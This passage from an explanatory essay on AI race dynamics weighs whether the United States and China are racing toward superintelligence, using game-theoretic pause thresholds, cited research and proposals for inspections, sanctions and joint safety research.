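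Sacrificing rules for speed makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would have slowed developers down a lot, and the extra speed improves security more than the missing rules harm it. Abiri disputes the last two conditions. On speed, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. A requirement to delay a dangerous model for six months would slow its developer down, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is.

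A government that accepts the sacrifice may also struggle to decide when to end it. Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that the Moon landing gave the space race a clear finish, but AI keeps improving without one. Even "artificial general intelligence" has no agreed definition, so a country could suspend its rules to win and never feel safe restoring them.

### Is China racing?

China's 2017 plan showed that it wants to be a leader in AI. In 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the roadmap when it argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

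None of this proves that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Alibaba is a company with products to sell, and American companies have announced similar ambitions. China could also meet its goal of becoming the main centre of AI innovation by making useful products that many people use, without trying to build a system that would let it dominate everyone else.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They saw none of the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their best models, and Xi Jinping has publicly promoted open AI. A government that expected AI to bring it world domination would have good reason to keep its best models secret.

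Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race was under way because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models were open. But low visible investment doesn't rule out a secret programme, and a country that is behind may give its models away mainly to weaken the leader's business. Some of those signs have also weakened since 2025. Far fewer AI researchers now move to the United States, and leading developers reveal less about their methods.

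American policy hasn't been consistent with a race either. Washington has loosened some chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and Trump has since called for unchallenged dominance. Rendall and colleagues fear that such talk could push China into a race it hasn't yet joined.

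### What if the rival races anyway?

The best argument for racing is that even if China isn't racing now, it might start later, and the United States might not find out in time. Good intentions are not enough if restraint leaves a country at the mercy of a rival it can't check on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its opponent will race regardless. They regard such certainty as unrealistic, but accept that without cooperation a race may be hard to avoid.

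Roussel and colleagues' formulas can show how much confidence a state needs. For two level countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, pausing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will pause is at least this high:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 6 | 13% |

Two officials who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about racing. One who thinks losing control of the technology would be only somewhat worse than losing to China needs strong evidence that China will hold back before agreeing to do the same. An official who fears that losing control would mean extinction might hold back even if there were only a small chance that China would too.

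Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race, argued that winning could improve safety. A country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by spending extra months on making its AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, because a leader that is known to be far ahead can take more precautions. But the country has to get that far ahead without an accident, and then be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would slow down, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

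Inspections could give each side more confidence in the other. Training a frontier model still takes large data centres, which are fairly easy to monitor, although inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. An agreement could become much harder to check once better algorithms let developers use smaller centres.

Penalties could also help by reducing what a country gains from cheating. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. If sanctions reduced the payoff from racing alone to 2, the country would do better to keep the agreement. The sanctions would have to be severe, because losing some trade wouldn't deter a country that expected to dominate the world. They might also have to cover more than two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37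 countries in 2020, though few of these could have afforded to train a frontier model.

Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail. It would improve the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it, and neither side would have to trust the other to slow down. But it probably wouldn't end the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can develop AI.
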